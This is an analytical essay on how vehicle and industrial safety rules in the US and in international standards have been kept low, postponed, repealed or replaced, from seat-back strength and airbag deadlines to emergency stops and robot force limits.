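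The federal minimum for seat strength was low from the start, rather than becoming outdated. In 1969 Derwyn Severy, who ran crash tests at the University of California, Los Angeles, recommended 11,300 newton-metres, about thirty times the legal figure. In 1976 he reported that seats from old and new cars, some thirty years old, had very similar strength and were all well above the federal minimum. Carmakers were therefore already exceeding that figure in the 1940s, before the government adopted it.

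A rule on head restraints then implied a higher minimum strength for seat backs than the seat standard set. From 1969 new cars needed head restraints, which had to withstand a rearward force of 890 newtons applied 65 millimetres below the top. The top had to be at least 700 millimetres above the hip. Because the seat back carries the head restraint, the rule implied that the seat back had to withstand a torque of at least 890 × (0.700 − 0.065), or 565 newton-metres. In December 2004 NHTSA raised the required height to 800 millimetres to reduce whiplash, the neck injury common in rear-end crashes. This raised the implied minimum torque to 890 × (0.800 − 0.065), or 654 newton-metres.

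A rule about necks had the side effect of raising the legal minimum for seat backs to 654, 75% higher than the number in the seat-back standard. This made no practical difference, because the agency's tests showed that seats already exceeded the new minimum by a wide margin.

### Fifty years of petitions

In 1974 Carl Nash of the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, asked NHTSA to test seats in a real crash with a dummy in them. Within weeks the agency proposed to do so and to merge the seat and head-restraint rules. Tests did not clearly show whether stiff or yielding seats were safer. In 1978 the agency listed the proposal among thirteen stalled projects that it might drop for lack of resources, received no comments, and dropped it the next year. Nobody had to lobby against it, which fits Galvin and Hacker's point that a rule can drift without an opponent.

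In 1989 Kenneth Saczalski, an engineer, petitioned for a seat-back strength limit of 6,330 newton-metres, 17 times the existing one, and Alan Cantor, a consultant on occupant restraints, asked for a rule against ramping. NHTSA granted both petitions, which obliges the agency to open a proceeding but not to issue a rule. Most carmakers objected. General Motors argued that its field data showed little benefit. Ford cited a study of real crashes in which the researchers thought rigid seats would probably make injuries worse. They reasoned that a seat back that yields absorbs energy and so puts less force on the neck, while a rigid one can throw the occupant forward again. Mercedes-Benz supported a stronger standard and said it already designed its seats to limit seat-back collapse. It had already paid for this protection, so it had a commercial reason to want the rule.

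The carmakers' argument had some merit. Whiplash is very common in rear-end crashes, while at most about 1% of those crashes cause a serious injury, so a rule that prevented a few seat collapses but caused many whiplash injuries could do net harm. A 1997 study found higher injury rates in pickup trucks, where the cab wall stops the seats from leaning back far. But many of those trucks may have had no head restraints, so they are poor evidence about stiff seats in modern cars.

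Newer work suggests that the choice between the two kinds of protection is less stark. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested 26 current seats it had already rated "Good" for protection against whiplash. All of them held a 78-kilogram dummy in a rear impact that changed the car's speed by 36.5 km/h, but their backs swung rearward by amounts ranging from 15 to 47 degrees. Heavier people put more force on a seat. In one real crash of about the same severity, a 141-kilogram driver came loose from the collapsing seat and suffered critical head and neck injuries, while the 68-kilogram front passenger had no recorded injury.

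NHTSA closed the 1989 proceeding in November 2004, four weeks before it issued the head-restraint rule. The agency explained in the Federal Register (2004), the US government's official journal, that its public agenda was for rules expected in the next year or so, and this one was not close to being issued. The underlying problem was evidence. Rear impacts caused less than 2% of moderate-to-severe injuries, and the agency could not tell how many of those were due to the seat.

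Safety advocates regard this as an excuse. Safety Research & Strategies' *Is NHTSA Ready to Strengthen Seat Backs?* quotes NHTSA's 1998 website, where the agency acknowledged that the standard required too little strength to keep a seat from failing in a severe rear impact. It also describes a later computer study that NHTSA commissioned on the front seat of a 2014 Honda Accord. The engineers concluded that a seat back should rotate less than 35 degrees in a crash, and that thicker, stronger steel in the frame under the seat would achieve this without much extra weight or cost. The study covered only one seat, but it weakens the claim that no practical remedy exists.

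Saczalski and Cantor petitioned again in 2014 and 2015. Saczalski now asked for 2,260 newton-metres, and Cantor asked for a crash test in which the seat back could rotate no more than 15 degrees. In 2021 Congress ordered the agency to begin updating the standard within two years. The agency published the resulting notice in July 2024. It granted the petitions in part, but found too little support for the specific numbers and asked the public what the minimum should be. It also raised the idea of a single standard for seats and head restraints with crash tests at low and high speed, much of which had been in the 1974 proposal.

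The 2024 notice is the latest published step in the proceeding. A mid-2026 survey by the law firm Covington (2026) of federal car-safety rulemaking covers seat belts, brakes and windscreen wipers but no seat-back proposal, so the limit appears to still be 373.

Seats have become much stronger without a higher legal minimum. NHTSA cites measurements of seats with a recliner mechanism on both sides, now a common design, that averaged 1,970 newton-metres in the 1990s and 2,360 in the 2000s, more than six times the minimum. Price competition evidently hasn't pushed seat strength down to the minimum. But a legal minimum matters most for the worst products, and Cantor's tests of newer vehicles found seats from 2.5 to 10 times as strong as required. A minimum near 2,000 newton-metres would force the weakest seats to improve without affecting the best.

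Families with children in the back seat would benefit most from stronger front seats. Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia found that children sitting behind a front seat that deformed in a rear impact had about twice the risk of injury. NHTSA objects that the study does not link the risk to the strength of the seat. It counted about 32 deaths a year in rear impacts among restrained children aged five or under in rear seats, with no clear trend. That figure covers every cause of death, including the back of the car crushing inwards.

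### The old limit as a defence in court

An outdated limit can do harm. In December 1998 a petitioner named Hogan told NHTSA that carmakers cited their compliance with FMVSS 207 when people injured in seat collapses sued them, and asked the agency to suspend the standard until it had a better one. If almost every seat passes easily, the standard does little to protect people in a crash, but a defendant can still use it to tell a jury that the seat met federal requirements.

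Under the federal Safety Act, a carmaker that meets a standard can still be liable at common law, though it can use its compliance as evidence. How much that evidence counts depends on the state. Kentucky presumes in favour of compliant products, which puts the injured person at a disadvantage from the start. Most of these disputes never reach a verdict. Cantor's firm, ARCCA, wrote in its 2015 petition that it had worked on hundreds of seat-back cases and that the vast majority had settled before trial. Compliance probably helps carmakers mainly by lowering what they have to offer in settlements.

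NHTSA granted Hogan's petition in the same limited sense as the others, and it lapsed with the rest in 2004.

### Removing dead text

In January 2026, NHTSA's *Request for Comment on Vestigial Vehicle Safety Regulations* (2026) asked the public to identify requirements that "no longer serve a functional safety purpose" but still impose costs, restrict design or block new technology. The agency received nearly forty comments, including one from Consumer Reports (2026), which has long campaigned for seat belts, airbags and automatic braking. MEMA (2026), which represents parts suppliers, said the aims behind the standards remain essential but some individual requirements are outdated or duplicate others.

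On June 3, 2026, NHTSA published 14 final rules deleting obsolete provisions, thirteen months after proposing the rules. One of them, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 216; Roof Crush Resistance* (2026), removes an old roof-strength standard that already has an upgraded successor, No. 216a. This does not reduce safety, and engineers no longer have to work out which of the two standards applies.

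The seat-back limit would be a harder candidate for deletion. It arguably meets the agency's description of a vestigial rule, since the head-restraint standard demands more. Deleting the number would leave front seats as they are, and defendants could no longer cite it, which is close to what Hogan wanted. But the same standard requires seats to stay fixed to the floor and folding seat backs to stay latched in a crash, and a hasty deletion could remove those requirements too.

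Deleting a number is also far easier than raising one. To raise the seat-back limit, NHTSA has to show that the new figure is practicable, meets a safety need and allows an objective test, and for decades it has failed to satisfy itself that a higher limit meets a safety need. An executive order of January 2025 widens the gap by requiring agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one. Covington notes that each of the 14 removals in June counts as a deregulatory action, so deleting those obsolete provisions would make room for one new rule.

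A bill before Congress, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026, would require NHTSA to review all its vehicle safety standards every four years and identify possible reforms. On that schedule, NHTSA would have reviewed the seat-back limit fourteen times since 1967. Those reviews could have helped if the reviewers had looked for limits to raise as well as limits to delete.

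## Postponement and repeal of safety rules

Postponing a safety rule requires less justification than weakening it. To halve the bumper test speeds in 1982, NHTSA had to argue that 5 mph was the wrong speed. An agency can move a compliance date by showing that some firms will not be ready. It can leave the requirement unchanged and even praise it, because it doesn't have to claim that the hazard is smaller than people thought or that the remedy doesn't work.

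Most of the evidence for a delay comes from the firms that want one, because carmakers know their own design schedules and the regulator does not. A firm that expects a postponement has good reason to put off spending on compliance, so as the deadline approaches it can truthfully say it cannot comply in time. Sometimes the firms are right to ask for more time, because a barely tested safety system can itself cause harm. The regulator has to tell these cases apart with little independent information.

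### Twelve years of airbag deadlines

FMVSS 208, the standard that eventually put airbags in American cars, began in 1967 as a requirement to fit seat belts. Too few people wore them, so the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, turned to "passive restraints", which protect occupants without any action on their part. These included airbags, which inflate when a sensor detects a crash, and automatic belts, which stay attached to the door and need no buckling.

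The department then spent more than a decade imposing, postponing and withdrawing the requirement, in about 60 official notices, as White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, recounted for the Supreme Court:

- 1969: The department proposes to require passive restraints.
- 1972: It sets a date. Cars built after August 15, 1975 must protect everyone in the front seats automatically. For the two years before that, carmakers may instead fit belts with an "ignition interlock", which stops the car from starting until the belts are connected.
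- 1974: Most carmakers have chosen the interlock, and drivers hate it. Congress bans any standard that requires or permits it, and gives itself a veto over future standards that rely on anything but belts.
- 1975: The department delays the passive requirement by a year.
- December 1976: Secretary William Coleman suspends it indefinitely and proposes a trial with up to 500,000 cars.
- 1977: Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, drops the trial and orders passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. Congress does not use its veto.
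- April 1981: Under a new president, the agency delays the date for large cars by a year, citing the industry's difficulties, and proposes to repeal the requirement.
- October 1981: It repeals the requirement.

Coleman's suspension shows that a safety rule can be postponed without evidence that it is unworkable. He accepted that passive restraints were technically and economically feasible, but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist them. In 1981 regulators delayed the requirement, then repealed it six months later. Most of the original airbag suppliers left the market during these years, which made each later deadline harder to meet.

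### What the Supreme Court required of a repeal

NHTSA based the repeal on how carmakers planned to comply with the rule, and did not claim that airbags were ineffective. In 1977 it had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags and 40% automatic belts. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and most of those belts would be easy to detach, so an owner could unhook the belt once and never use it again. The agency said it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and that the cost of about $1 billion was no longer reasonable.

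The automatic belts that NHTSA first accepted did not detach. The agency later allowed detachable ones at a manufacturer's request, after assurances that safety would not suffer. It then abandoned the whole requirement because the relaxed version would not work.

State Farm and other insurers sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court found the repeal unlawful. The carmakers' association had argued that courts should review a repeal as lightly as a refusal to make a rule. Justice White rejected this because the Safety Act provides the same review for orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a standard. He also reasoned that an agency that adopts a rule has judged that it serves the purposes Congress set, so a court should presume that keeping the rule serves them best. An agency may change its mind, but it must give a reasoned explanation. The presumption is against unexplained change,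 so an agency that tightened a rule without giving reasons would fail too.

The test is modest, and judges may not substitute their own view for the agency's. The agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to its choice. It normally fails the test if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be attributed to its expertise.

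NHTSA's clearest failure was not addressing an airbag requirement. If detachable belts were the problem, the obvious answer was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which the agency still considered effective. Its explanation did not discuss that option. The industry's lawyers offered reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but Justice White held that a court can consider only the reasons the agency gave. All nine justices agreed on the airbag ruling.

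The justices split five to four on detachable belts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary belts. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars with automatic belts also had interlocks and their buyers were not typical, and White accepted that the agency was entitled to make that judgment. But he thought it had overlooked inertia. A driver must buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it. Between 20 and 50% of motorists wore belts sometimes, so there was reason to expect belt use to rise among them. The four dissenters on this point thought the agency's explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model".

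The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without reinstating the requirement, so the agency could have repealed it again with better reasons. The old compliance dates no longer applied. While the case was running, an appeals court had set a deadline of September 1983, and NHTSA, relying on what manufacturers told it, replied that September 1985 was the earliest practicable date. An unlawful repeal could therefore still have given the industry about three more years.

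The Supreme Court could weaken an agency's duty to explain a reversal. Pierce (2026) noted in *Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that the six Republican-appointed justices emphasise the text when interpreting statutes, and that the strong version of the duty is hard to find in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. If the Court cut the duty back, a repeal like the one in 1981 would be easier to defend.

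### Airbags in every car, and what the wait cost

In July 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule requiring automatic belts or airbags in all cars after 1989, unless states with two-thirds of the population had passed seat-belt laws that met certain criteria, according to the Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001).

By the time the rule applied in full, buyers had begun to matter more than regulators. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) reports that airbags won out over automatic belts because customers believed they were safer, and that carmakers dropped their opposition in the early 1990s, once driver airbags had shown strong sales appeal. Albaum, a former officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, did not claim to be neutral, but a campaigner for regulation would have little reason to invent a point in the market's favour. In December 1991 Congress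 passed a law requiring airbags. *Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208* (Kratzke, 1995) gives 1998 as the year from which all cars and light trucks had to have them, 29 years after the first notice.

A safety rule for new cars takes effect slowly, as old cars leave the road, so a delay causes few extra deaths at first. But it also delays every later stage. If nothing else changes, the total number of lives lost is the length of the delay in years multiplied by the number of lives the rule would save each year once every car complies. In 1980 NHTSA estimated that number at 9,000 for automatic protection. The 1977 rule would have covered every new car by the 1984 model year, and the 1984 rule did so at least five years later, so the estimated loss is 45,000 lives or more.

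That figure is an upper limit, and the real loss was probably far smaller. Carmakers planned to meet the 1977 rule with belts that many owners would have detached, and in 1981 NHTSA thought the rule might have little benefit. Seat-belt use also rose during the 1980s as states passed belt laws, which left fewer deaths for automatic devices to prevent.

### Automatic braking: a deadline that may move to 2031

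In 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require automatic emergency braking on all new passenger vehicles. These systems detect an imminent crash and apply the brakes if the driver does not. The law let the department set the compliance date. NHTSA adopted the rule, FMVSS 127, in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 1, 2029 to comply.

Nearly all new cars already have some form of automatic braking, but FMVSS 127 requires much more than most of them can do. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) lists the main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. NHTSA estimates that the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

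The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In November 2024 the agency made some changes but kept most of it. The association's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers, make cars more expensive and do little for safety. The association went to court on January 17, 2025. Three days later a new administration ordered a freeze on pending rules, and in February the department asked the court to suspend the case while it reviewed the standard. Nobody opposed the request, and the case has been on hold since, so no court has ruled on whether the standard is sound.

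On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The headline of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* is premature, because the 2029 date remains the law until the agency issues a final rule. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

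NHTSA argues that automatic emergency braking "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. A system that brakes for no reason on a motorway could also cause crashes, and NHTSA is asking for data on how often that happens. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) argues against the delay, saying that the industry already had more than five years, that some form of the technology is in 90% of new cars, and that NHTSA's parent department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

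The 90% figure counts systems that would fail the rule, so it doesn't show that carmakers can meet it. But NHTSA's test results are also weak evidence for a delay. Cars from the 2025 model year went on sale about five years before the deadline, and a long lead time is meant to make firms develop what they can't build yet. If the agency moves the date whenever the technology lags, the rule will require only what carmakers can already do.

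NHTSA's estimates imply that a two-year delay would result in up to 720 more deaths and 48,000 more injuries. The toll would be lower if many cars met the standard early, or if carmakers really could not have met it by 2029. NHTSA is also seeking comment on core elements of the rule, including whether it is practicable, so more than the compliance date may change.

### Seat-belt reminders: the date moved and the text stayed

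In 2012 Congress told NHTSA to begin work on a rule requiring a warning when people in rear seats are not wearing their belts. The agency finished the rule in January 2025. The rule's front-seat requirements were to apply from September 2026 and its rear-seat requirements from September 2027. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save about 50 lives and prevent more than 500 injuries a year once fully in force.

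On April 6, 2026, NHTSA moved both compliance dates for its seat belt reminder rule to September 2028 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems*, 2026). The carmakers' association had reported from a survey of its members that they usually need 24 to 36 months to validate new software on a single model, while the rule gave them 15 months for all their models. Safety groups had argued that one year was enough for the rear seats.

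NHTSA made the change without first asking for public comment, which agencies may do for "good cause". It reasoned that by the end of a comment period, some manufacturers would already have paused or cancelled models for the 2027 model year, so the extra time would have come too late for manufacturers to use. The argument is plausible, but a regulator can make it for almost any delay that it starts considering late enough.

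The harm from the delay is also hard to estimate, because NHTSA could not identify which models were in difficulty or estimate the effect on safety. It still wrote that it did not expect any decrease in safety. That holds only if the carmakers that could have met the 2026 date still meet it voluntarily, or if the others could not have complied at all. The agency's own figures imply that delaying the rule by two years for front seats and one year for rear seats would lead to at most 50 to 100 additional deaths.

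NHTSA refused most requests to change the substance of the rule. Carmakers wanted a single warning light for both front seats that did not show which belt was unfastened, but the agency required the display to identify the seat. A sensor maker wanted the tests to use a small adult instead of a six-year-old child, but the agency refused because children aged 12 or under make up more than half of rear-seat passengers.

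The delay also counts as one of the ten deregulatory actions that NHTSA must take for each new rule. An agency that wants to adopt a new rule therefore has an incentive to postpone an old one, even one it supports. In the summer of 2026, according to Covington, NHTSA also proposed giving vehicles over 10,000 pounds three more years to meet a new test for seat-belt anchorages.

### A cybersecurity duty that lasted ten months

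In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into at least eight American communications companies. The hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that carriers already had a legal duty to secure their networks.

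The FCC ruled that a wiretapping law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, requires carriers to protect their networks from hackers. The Act obliges carriers to prevent anyone from intercepting calls on their "switching premises" without lawful authority. The commission reasoned that this means keeping out hackers as well as overreaching police, and that an intruder could reach the wiretapping equipment through an office system. It concluded that carriers were unlikely to comply without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, requiring more than a password to log in and fixing known flaws. The ruling took effect immediately. At the same time, the FCC proposed rules that would have required many kinds of communications companies to write and follow security plans.

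Three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, opposed them. The commission rescinded the ruling in November 2025. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) argues that the 1994 Act covers interceptions only within the switching premises, not across the whole network. It also argues that the Act does not cover stored data, because courts have read "interception" to mean capturing messages in transit, and concludes that the FCC can't enforce the Act without first making rules under it.

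The legal objections are fairly strong, since the ruling stretched a law about wiretaps to cover passwords on office computers. The FCC's policy argument is weaker. The commission called the ruling ineffective because it did not respond to the nature of the threat, but wrote in the same document that Salt Typhoon got in through known and avoidable weaknesses, which basic precautions address. In place of the ruling, the commission pointed to voluntary steps such as faster patching and tighter access controls. The evidence that carriers have taken these steps comes mainly from the carriers' own associations, and a carrier can abandon them without breaking any rule.

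The ruling was easy to remove because the FCC had adopted it without public notice or comment and had never published it in the Federal Register. The comment period on the accompanying rules never opened. The FCC wrote in its 2025 order that there was "no record for the Commission to address". By contrast, it kept its security requirements for undersea cable operators, which it had adopted after notice and comment.

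### What legal form adds

The record matters because opponents of a repeal can use it. In the airbag case the Court relied on NHTSA's own findings that airbags worked and would save thousands of lives a year, and asked why the agency had ignored them. The FCC's ruling left no comparable record. Notice and comment takes the regulator a year or more at the start, but it produces evidence that a later administration has to address.

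A well-documented rule is still easy to postpone. The Safety Act lets courts review amendments as well as repeals, so anyone harmed by a delay could in theory challenge it. But the agency would only have to defend its judgement about lead time, and manufacturers hold most of the evidence on that. A lawsuit against a two-year delay might also take most of the two years.

Statutes protect safety rules more strongly, depending on what Congress specifies. The 2021 law requires a braking standard, so NHTSA could not simply abolish the existing one, but it can propose a new date because Congress left the date open. The 1991 airbag law specified both the device and a timetable, and carmakers met the timetable. Customers wanted airbags by then, so nobody knows whether the timetable would have held if the industry had resisted.

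Only enacted text affects how strong the reasons for repealing a safety rule must be. In the airbag case, the appeals court demanded stronger reasons because Congress had let the 1977 standard stand and had later voted for similar ideas in a bill that never became law. The Supreme Court rejected that approach.

Statutes can also make a mistake hard to reverse. The 1974 ban on interlocks removed a device that had probably raised belt use, and no later secretary could bring it back by regulation. Lawmakers sometimes postpone statutory deadlines, as the European Union's did with those in its medical device law and its AI Act.

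## Industrial control: from prescribed safeguards to reliability targets

Committees sometimes remove a safety clause from a standard because they have found a better way to control the same hazard. Older standards for factory machines contain many prescriptive requirements, which name the device a builder must use. Newer editions often replace these with performance requirements, which set a result and leave the design open. Someone comparing editions could easily mistake this for weakening, since a "shall" disappears in both cases. The protection has survived if the new clause covers the same hazard and sets a result that an outsider can check, and if somebody does check it. If the new clause only lets the manufacturer decide, the committee has lowered the requirement.

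### Emergency stops in NFPA 79

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private American standards body, publishes NFPA 79, the electrical standard for industrial machinery. It grew out of the machine-tool industry's first electrical standard, written in 1941, according to the history in NFPA (1997). The committee for the 1997 edition had 14 members, four of them from manufacturers, and its chair represented the electricians' union.

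NFPA 79 sorts stops into three categories. A Category 0 stop cuts the power at once and lets the machine coast to a halt. A Category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power. A Category 2 stop halts the machine and leaves the power on. The rules for emergency stops changed as follows:

| Edition | Emergency-stop rule |
|---|---|
| 1997 | A Category 0 emergency stop may contain only hard-wired electromechanical parts and may not depend on electronic logic or a network. In a Category 1 stop, electromechanical parts must make the final cut in power. |
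| 2002 | An exception allows electronic logic and networks that a laboratory has listed for the purpose. Electromechanical parts must still make the final cut. |
| 2007 | Safety-rated electronic devices, such as motor drives, may make the final cut. |
| 2021 | A risk assessment decides the category. Power may stay on if cutting it would create further risks, provided the machine monitors the stop and cuts the power if the stop fails. |

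The 1997 rule reflected distrust of the programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs most factory machines. Design World's *Benefits of Integrating Safety into Drives* (2009) reports that the PLCs of the 1970s could get stuck in a loop, so the standard required a separate device to protect people from the controller. In a hard-wired circuit, pressing the button or severing a wire breaks the circuit, so many faults stop the machine. Control Design's *Machine Safety Update* explains that failures of electronic parts are harder to anticipate without sophisticated self-monitoring.

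The 2002 edition set conditions for relying on a computer for safety, which Control Design's *There's safety in machines* (2007) reproduces. After any single failure, the system had to shut the machine down safely, keep it from running until someone had corrected the fault, and prevent an unintended start afterwards. It also had to protect people as well as hard-wired controls, follow an approved design standard and be "listed", meaning that a testing laboratory had evaluated it for this use. Safety PLCs meet such conditions with duplicate communication channels, built-in test points and several devices that can each interrupt the current.

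The new clause replaced the old one and was stricter in one respect. The 1997 emergency-stop clause specified which kind of part builders should use but did not require them to consider what would happen if a relay's contacts welded shut. The 2002 exception required them to consider the failure of every component. It also introduced an outside check, which matters because NFPA has no power to police compliance and does not test products.

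Money was part of the motive. Builders complained about the "unnecessary costs" of hard-wired systems, according to Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003), and a Schneider Electric manager thought the code was "emerging from the Dark Ages". When one of 20 stop devices wired in series tripped, finding out which one could take a long time. Siemens, which sells safety PLCs, also had a say in the rules through its representative on the NFPA 79 committee, according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006). The 1997 edition already allowed Category 1 emergency stops, although that article says the 2002 edition was the first to do so.

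Most firms did not quickly adopt the cheaper programmable safety systems once the change permitted them, just as most did not quickly adopt the weaker bumpers permitted in the 1980s. A year after the change, Control Design found no upsurge in programmable systems, because American customers were still asking for hard-wired ones. An engineer at Klockner Bartelt, a packaging-machine builder, preferred relays because nobody could alter them from outside, whereas a PLC was easier to modify without authorisation.

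The 2007 edition made an exception that allowed the last electromechanical part to be removed from the chain. An electronic drive, which controls a motor's speed, can stop the motor by blocking the signals that make it turn, without disconnecting the drive from the mains. Rockwell Automation (2011), which sells these drives, dates the exception to September 2006 and promises manufacturers "a significant cost savings" in equipment, wiring and cabinet space. The drive still has to meet the relevant safety standards, so this change too replaced one safeguard with another.

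The change in the 2021 edition is harder to judge. In 1997 every machine needed a Category 0 stop. According to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2022), the 2021 text requires at least one stop function and leaves the number and category to the risk assessment and the machine's functional requirements. It also permits an emergency stop that keeps the power on, which is close to the Category 2 stop that Automation World described in 2006 as unacceptable for emergencies by global consensus. There are good reasons for the exception, since a lifting arm might drop its load if it lost power. The machine must also still cut the power if it detects that the stop has failed. But the clause applies "in some cases", and the manufacturer may decide which ones through its own assessment. A careless assessment would lower the protection without breaking any rule a buyer could easily point to.

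The same edition also tightened the rule on emergency-stop devices, which now have to be listed as such. Intertek, which certifies machinery, told its clients that it would withdraw any report not updated to the 2021 edition by June 2024. A manufacturer therefore could not keep its certificate by relying on the edition in force when it designed the machine.

There is little evidence on injuries. Control Design reports that Johnson & Johnson had 23 amputations among its workers worldwide in 1982 and had gone more than 14 months without one by September 2006. The company had adopted a broad safety strategy, so the figures are weak evidence about programmable controllers. An emergency stop is only a backup. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* notes that it does not prevent people from being exposed to a hazard, so guards and interlocks have to provide most of the protection.

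### Robots without fences

Industrial robots traditionally worked behind a fence, with a gate that stopped the robot when it opened. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for these robots, dates from 1992. Its 2006 revision let robots share space with people under certain conditions. One option was to cap the robot's power at 80 watts or its static force at 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-kilogram object. The 2011 revision dropped those two figures and relied on a risk assessment. Builders then had a performance requirement but no agreed numbers until 2016, when ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification with a lower status than a full standard, supplied detailed ones.

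ISO/TS 15066 describes two main ways for a robot to move on its own without a fence. In the first, called speed and separation monitoring, sensors track people and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. The minimum distance is the sum of how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes, how far the robot travels in that time, and an allowance for reach and measurement error. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is moving at 1 metre per second and takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time, while the robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and perhaps 0.2 metres while braking. With 0.2 metres for reach and error, the robot has to begin stopping when the person is 1.3 metres away.

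The other method, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people but limits how hard. The specification draws on experiments at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on volunteers' bodies until the pressure began to hurt. It sets limits for different parts of the body, such as 140 newtons for the chest and 110 for the abdomen when the robot clamps a person against something. For a brief bump in which the person can recoil, the limits are twice as high, except for the head, which a robot should not touch in normal operation.

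A builder can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring:

v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part and μ is the combined mass of the robot and the body part, 1/(1/m₁ + 1/m₂). ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. It sets the robot's mass at the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load counts as 12 kilograms. The combined mass is 9.2 kilograms, and the robot may hit a chest at up to 280 / √(9.2 × 25,000), or about 0.58 metres per second, with a lower limit for heavier loads.

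Unlike a force limit, a fence is visible to an inspector and can catch a part that flies out of the gripper. A robot that meets a force limit may stop meeting it when someone fits a new tool or speeds up the program. Injury depends on pressure as well as force, so an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper can injure someone if it carries a blade. The limits therefore apply to a particular use of the robot, not to the robot in general.

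The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 reflects this. It brings the contents of ISO/TS 15066 into the main standard, replaces the term "collaborative robots" with "collaborative applications", and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also specifies how reliable individual safety functions must be, since a speed limit protects nobody if the controller that enforces it fails. Moving the limits from a technical specification into the standard strengthened them nine years after they first appeared. Overall, this is a replacement, provided that the installer measures the forces again after each change.

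### Safety integrity levels

The 2002 edition of NFPA 79 called for protection equivalent to hard-wired controls but did not quantify it. A year later Frank Watkins, who managed safety controllers at Rockwell, complained that the standard lacked details to help users decide what level of safety to apply. An appendix did refer to IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission began publishing in 1998.

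IEC 61508 grades a safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, such as a valve that shuts off fuel when pressure rises too high, the level depends on the average probability that the function fails when needed:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Fails once in 10 to 100 demands |
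| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Fails once in 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Fails once in 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Fails once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

Engineers choose the level by working back from an acceptable accident rate. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every ten years, and the company will accept one rupture in 2,000 years. The shut-off may then fail no more than once in 200 demands, a probability of 0.005, which falls in SIL 2. For functions that act often or continuously, as on most factory machines, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

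The probability covers only random hardware faults. A software error is in every copy of the product from the first day, so IEC 61508 sets requirements for how firms specify, write, test and modify the system. These become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. The standard also limits the level a firm can claim for a design in which a single fault disables the safety function.

The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole chain of sensor, controller and valve or motor, since any of them can fail. A certificate for one part only limits the level the chain can reach. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified Rockwell Automation's safety option for two of its drives as suitable for functions up to SIL 2. In a worked example of a high-pressure shutdown, Rockwell Automation warns that anyone who uses different components has to redo the calculation.

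### How a longer test interval costs a level

A shut-off valve may sit open for years. If it sticks, nobody notices until an emergency or a test. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and for a single device the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

PFD ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the rate of such failures per hour and T is the number of hours between tests. The probability that the valve has already failed is close to zero just after a test and climbs to about λT just before the next one, so the average is half of that.

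At one dangerous undetected failure per million hours, the two intervals compare as follows:

- Yearly tests: 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, which is SIL 2.
- Tests every three years: 0.000001 × 26,280 / 2 = 0.013, which is SIL 1.

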